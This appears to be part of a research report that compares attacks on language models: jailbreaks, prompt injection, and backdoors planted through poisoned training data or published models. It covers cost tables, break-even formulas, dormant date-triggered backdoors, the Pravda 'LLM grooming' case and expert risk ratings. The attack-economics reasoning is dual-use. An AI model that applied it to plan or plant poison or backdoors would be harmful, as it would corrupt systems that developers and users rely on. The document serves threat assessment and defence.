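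When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the provider's refusal rules and usage logs no longer apply and the provider has no audit trail, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. The developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker who only wants harmful answers therefore has little reason to poison anything if an open-weight model is capable enough.

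### The attacks compared

The table lists figures for direct attacks and for placing poison. The costs of the two backdoor routes don't include the attacker's own time.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection or poisoned document | Backdoor planted through web pages | Backdoored model published by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Minutes to over 7 expert hours, or $58 to over $14,000 by random search | Developing the text (12 to 200 contest attempts per success) and planting it | About 190,000 attempted placements by one estimate, possibly millions | From under $50 to about $40,000 for training, plus persuading people to use it |
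| Cost per use | One prompt | Almost nothing while the text stays up; otherwise a new email or page | Almost nothing if users supply the trigger; otherwise the cost of delivering it | Same as for web pages |
| Delay | Seconds | Until the model reads the text | Months or years | Until someone adopts the model |
| Feedback | Immediate | Immediate if the attacker can query the system; otherwise only through the effects | None until the model's release | Full before publication, little afterwards |
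| Chance of success | High for a universal jailbreak until the operator blocks it | 0.5 to 8.5% per contest attempt, by model | Unknown | Measurable for the backdoor, unknown for adoption |
| Traces | Prompts and account in the operator's log | Planted text, and the agent's record of what it read and did | Planted pages and changed parameters | Model file and publisher's account |
| Reuse | Many requests, and sometimes other models | Many readers of the same text, and sometimes other models | Every copy of the model; the next model only if it learns the poison again | Every download of that version |
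| Ease of repair | Often quick on a hosted model, impossible on downloaded copies | Delete the text, though similar attacks may still work | Block the trigger if someone finds it; otherwise perhaps retrain | Return to the original model |

The repair entries for backdoors apply only after someone has noticed a problem, and the auditors and scanners in the blind trials often failed to detect one.

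### The cost per successful use

A poisoner pays most of the cost in advance, so the price of each use depends on how many uses follow. Let *C* be the total outlay and *q* the probability that the poison gets into the training data, that the model learns the backdoor, and that the backdoor survives later training. If all of this happens, the attacker can use the backdoor successfully *u* times. If any of it fails, the number of uses is zero, but the attacker has still spent *C*. The expected number of successful uses is *q* × *u*, so the expected outlay per successful use is

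*C*/(*q* × *u*)

With invented figures of $5,000 for the outlay, a 10 per cent chance of success and 100 uses, this comes to $5,000/(0.1 × 100) = $500. If a direct attack costs *d* per success, the two methods cost the same when

*u* = *C*/(*q* × *d*)

At an equally invented $100 per direct success, the answer is 500 uses, and poisoning is cheaper only above that number.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one part of the invented example:

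| Change | Successful uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Inside access raises *q* to 80% | 63 |
| Delivering the trigger costs $20 each time | 625 |
| The direct attack is a $278 jailbreak that works 100 times before the operator blocks it | About 18,000 |
| The direct attack is a $14,000 jailbreak that also works 100 times | About 360 |

In the third row, each use of the backdoor saves the attacker $80 instead of $100. If delivering the trigger cost as much as a direct attack, the attacker would never recover the cost of poisoning, however often they used the backdoor. This could easily happen when the attacker has to hide the trigger in a web page, because the same page could carry an ordinary prompt injection. But a meaningless phrase is less likely to be blocked than an instruction, so the trigger may still be cheaper to deliver.

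The formula counts successful uses, and an unreliable backdoor needs more inputs to produce them. Zhan and colleagues measured a 7 per cent attack success rate in one coding agent after further training. At that rate, 500 successes would take about 7,100 inputs containing the trigger. Each appearance of the payload raises the chance that someone notices it and ends the campaign.

An average also does not show the risk of getting nothing. With *q* at 10 per cent, nine campaigns in ten fail. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one working backdoor, an attacker would need 22 independent campaigns, at a total cost of $110,000. The actual cost may be higher, because campaigns aimed at the same developer could all fail at the same filter. Someone trying jailbreaks risks much less money on each attempt and can stop as soon as one works.

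Better defences against direct attacks make poisoning relatively cheaper. In the formula, the number of uses needed to break even is inversely proportional to *d*. But an attacker who doesn't need a particular model can often switch to a cheaper target. In Timm and colleagues' July 2026 test, the hardest model cost more than a hundred times as much to attack as the easiest.

### When poisoning is worth more than it costs

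The comparison only matters to an attacker who can attack the model directly. Suppose a company runs a coding model on a network without internet access and allows only its staff to use it. An outsider can't type a jailbreak or plant a web page for the model to read. A backdoor could still work if an employee unknowingly supplies the trigger during normal work, such as the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues tested.

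The payload must also be able to do harm from inside that network. A command that downloads a program from the attacker's server would fail without an internet connection. Insecure code would not need a connection, and the company might later ship it in a product that the attacker can reach. The attacker still has to get the poison into a model that this company will choose, without knowing which one.

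An attacker may also pay more for poisoning because it lets them be absent when the harm occurs. If a backdoor responds to a topic or a date, the attacker's last action may have been posting a comment two years earlier, and an investigator would first have to realise that training data caused the model's behaviour.

Poisoning can also reach people the attacker could not target individually. A jailbreak changes the answers in the attacker's own conversation, while a planted preference for one company's products could affect everyone who asks the model for advice. An attacker can do this more cheaply with poisoned documents if the assistant searches the web, but these documents have no effect on a model that answers from what it learned in training.

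## Deployed systems and expert judgement: what has been seen outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a widely used model contains a dormant backdoor planted through its training data. The makers of the Gaperon models and of the Jane Street puzzle disclosed that the models they released had backdoors. Minnich and colleagues' November 2026 article on coding agents is research into what poisoned datasets and models can do, and the cheap open-weight backdoor that Digital Trends reported was a demonstration.

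People outside the laboratory try to influence what models learn. The attempts that researchers and journalists have documented are propaganda or protest, and nobody has reported a trigger in any of them.

### A search for tampered pictures

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that a real attacker had used lapsed domains to poison an image dataset. They thought this quite possible, because the method is easy and had been available for years. They searched for domains where both the pictures and the owner had changed since the dataset's release, using public registration records to find the date of the last purchase.

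The original pictures were available for CC-3M. When pictures were compared by appearance, only one domain with more than ten pictures met both conditions. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every picture request with an advertisement. Comparing exact files added two domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse and re-encoded the pictures.

LAION-400M was harder to check because its makers had kept only a numerical summary of each picture. By August 2022, 183 million of the 408 million pictures no longer closely matched their summaries, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one such picture. Carlini and colleagues checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none of the domains seemed malicious.

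That is about one domain in a thousand. If they had picked 3,000 of the 4.2 million domains at random and found nothing, they could have been 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 4,200 were malicious. An attacker who replaced a few hundred pictures would not have stood out among the 700 most changed domains, and one who altered pictures only slightly would have passed the comparison. The CC-3M result is firmer, but that dataset is less than a hundredth of the size. The search also covered only pictures, so it provides no evidence about poisoned text.

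### The Pravda network

The best-known alleged case of poisoning is the Pravda network, which consisted of about 150 websites in March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, and The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them.

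In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, proposed that the articles were meant to be read by machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming". It inferred this largely from the number of articles and from how awkward the pages were for people to use. Its researchers were cautious about motive and wrote of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

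Better evidence of intent comes from a different Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The documents reportedly include plans for reference websites that AI developers would scrape into their datasets. For Germany, they describe more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the account is right, somebody did set out to poison training data, but the documents don't show that any model changed. The plans were discovered through the leak, not by testing a model.

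News coverage often confuses training data with text that a chatbot finds by searching the web. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data, but the article quotes a sentence about "retrieved data" from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Only corrupting the training data is data poisoning in the strict sense. A tester can often tell which source an answer came from by repeating the question with web search switched off.

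### Text that chatbots look up

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* because NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation.

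Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test, entering 13 prompts 32 times each across four chatbots in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The citations all came in response to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to prompts modelled on stories that only Pravda sites carried. The researchers therefore find little evidence of grooming and blame data voids, which are subjects on which a search finds little reliable material.

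But data voids and grooming can occur together. Someone who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a subject that no reliable outlet has covered, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. In their study, the tactic had little effect on questions where better sources existed, although they tested only three prompts of that kind.

Later tests give very different rates. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports a test by the think tank Demos, which used claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies followed four assistants during the 2026 Latvian election.

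| Test | Answers | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Claims from the Pravda network | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, relayed by InternetUA | 3,000 | Claims from Prigozhin's organisation | About 17% supported or amplified them |
| GDI | 256 | Contested subjects with little other coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Latvian election | 34.6% of answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources, 4.0% in Latvian |

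The last row counts citations, and the answers in that study were generally factual. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from the choice of questions, so none of these rates measures the share of all chatbot answers that contain propaganda.

The Latvian results weaken the case against Pravda in particular. The network supplied only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and most came from openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure didn't rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the exposure mainly to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. But hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids can't explain.

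The German broadcaster NDR also found a gap between the network's effort and its results. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that NDR analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German Pravda site and concluded that their main audience was chatbots. The chatbots NDR tested cited the network in 2 of 30 queries.

The highest estimate of harm comes from the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, which puts Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine at 500,000 or more a month in the European Union. The group multiplied four estimates, starting with the number of people who use chatbots for news, which it treated as a number of visits. If each estimate were double the true value, the result would be sixteen times too high.

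### Text learned in training

Some of the propaganda has reached the data that developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes an audit of Common Crawl that found articles from the Pravda network, the Russian state outlet RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, researchers could prompt a major open-weight model to reproduce such content almost word for word.

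A model that can recite an article when prompted has very probably trained on the text or a copy of it. But reciting an article is a much weaker effect than asserting its claims in an ordinary answer. And most pages in Common Crawl never reach a model, as the Olmo 3 filters show.

Wikipedia is another route into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A model learns little from a link alone, but the article around it may repeat the linked site's claims, and developers tend to trust Wikipedia more than an unknown news site.

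The strongest evidence that propaganda changes models through training concerns ordinary state media, which governments have published for human readers for decades. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers call this cross-country result correlational, but conclude from six studies together that state control of the media already affects models through their training data.

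The amount of state media in training data makes this plausible. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training. They made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the text in Uyghur, a far larger share than any campaign of planted comments would reach.

Waight and colleagues asked the same questions in Chinese and English and found a stronger slant in the Chinese answers. The language of the prompt works somewhat like a trigger here, but the researchers didn't have to guess a secret phrase to find the slant.

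A developer can also filter out propaganda from known publishers. *TildeOpen LLM* did this with Russian state propaganda and cited the Pravda network as a reason. Such a filter depends on knowing who published the text, so it would miss an attacker who posted comments on other people's pages.

### Open campaigns to spoil training data

Some opponents of AI want to make future models less useful, partly in protest at companies that train on creative work without permission. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, supporters discuss flooding the web with misleading AI-generated text and uploading deliberately corrupted files. Artists use a program called Nightshade to make their pictures harder for a model to learn from, through changes that people barely notice.

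These campaigns became known because their supporters promote them. They aim to make models generally unreliable, which requires no trigger, so ordinary tests should reveal any success. TechRadar reports no measured effect on a model.

A large effect on a leading language model is unlikely. Developers already filter their data and can exclude a site openly labelled as poison, and accurate text on the same subject would usually outweigh the false statements that got through. TechRadar sees more risk in systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. That concern fits the experiments better, because a few thousand false documents could make up a noticeable share of a small dataset.

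### What the lack of confirmed cases shows

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of an attack. Let *π* be the probability, before considering the silence, that somebody has planted a backdoor in a widely used model. Let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard about it by now. If nobody has heard anything, the probability becomes

*π*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *πd*)

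With an even chance at the start and *d* at 10 per cent, this is 0.45/0.95, or about 47 per cent. The silence has hardly changed the estimate. The table gives the result for other assumptions:

| Chance that the public would have heard | Starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.5% |

A lack of public reports is better evidence against many attacks than against a few. If 29 attacks had taken place, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be just under 5 per cent.

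Nobody has measured *d*, but there are reasons to think it is low. Someone has to notice the behaviour, trace it to the training data, establish that it was deliberate and then publish. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, all four would happen about 6 per cent of the time. Few entrants in the Jane Street contest identified a large model's backdoor, even though they all knew there was something to find. A backdoor set to trigger on a future date would not yet have produced any behaviour to notice.

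A campaign can also be exposed without anyone examining a model, as happened when the Russian plans leaked. This risk makes *d* higher for an organisation with many staff than for one person with a few hundred documents. Each use of the backdoor also raises *d*.

The opposing view is that attackers have little reason to poison data, so *π* was small from the start. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are usually cheaper. Criminals already buy lapsed domains, as Carlini and colleagues note, but they use them to spread malware, take over email addresses or show advertisements, all of which pay sooner than poisoning a dataset. Alyukov and colleagues make a similar point about hostile groups, which routinely use chatbots to write phishing messages and translate. Russian state media also reach chatbot users through ordinary web searches, without changing any model's parameters.

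Someone who accepts that attackers have cheaper methods might start with a 5 per cent estimate of the chance of an undetected attack and lower it to 4.5 per cent because none has been reported. The two sides can therefore agree that the lack of reports is weak evidence and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten, because they disagree about attackers' motives. The argument from cheaper methods is convincing for ordinary crime. It is weaker for an intelligence agency that wants to affect a system it can't reach directly, and such an agency would probably also be harder to catch.

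### Official guidance and expert ratings

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the guidance says organisations should verify where data comes from when they collect it and check its quality, because data affects every phase of an AI system's life. The summary includes no estimate of how often attacks happen.

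Checking a file's origin would help against lapsed domains but much less against a poisoned comment on a genuine news page, because the page does come from the news site. Fluent poisoned text can also pass quality checks.

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, but they tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and put the documents directly into the training data, which is far easier than getting them there from the web. ExecutiveGov goes further than these experiments when it says that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. The documents also taught the models to react to a trigger, so the experiments don't show how many articles would make a model present Russian propaganda as fact. Centrum.cz nevertheless treats 250 documents as enough to get information into a model.

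Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, give numerical ratings to 50 attacks on models used in education. They score each attack from 0 to 10 on five criteria and take the average, a method known as DREAD. Some of their ratings are:

| Attack | Damage | Repeatability | Ease of attack | Users affected | Ease of finding the weakness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
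| Pretraining poisoning | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning poisoning | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Pretrained backdoor | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Direct prompt injection | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Multi-step jailbreak | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 9 |

Zahid and colleagues found the attacks through a literature review, but security and education experts on their own team scored them using their own judgement. The team calls the scores subjective and expects other experts to give different ones.

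The averages rank direct prompt attacks above poisoning, which agrees with the measured costs, but several of the underlying scores do not. A 10 for ease of attack means that the attacker needs no special skill or can use existing tools and information, which is hard to reconcile with the work of getting text through a developer's filters. The 5 for users affected means that the attack affects a group of users, although every copy of a poisoned pretrained model carries the poison.

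These errors partly cancel out in the average. Lowering the first row's scores for repeatability and ease of attack to 2.5 would reduce its average from 7 to 4. Also raising its scores for damage and users affected to 10 would bring the average back up to 6. An attack that is difficult but severe can get nearly the same rating as one that is easy but mild, though the two need different defences.

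The method also does not account for stealth. Its last criterion is how easily an attacker can find the weakness, and no criterion covers how hard the attack is for the victim to notice. A backdoor that stayed dormant for years would get the same score as one the developer discovered on the first day.
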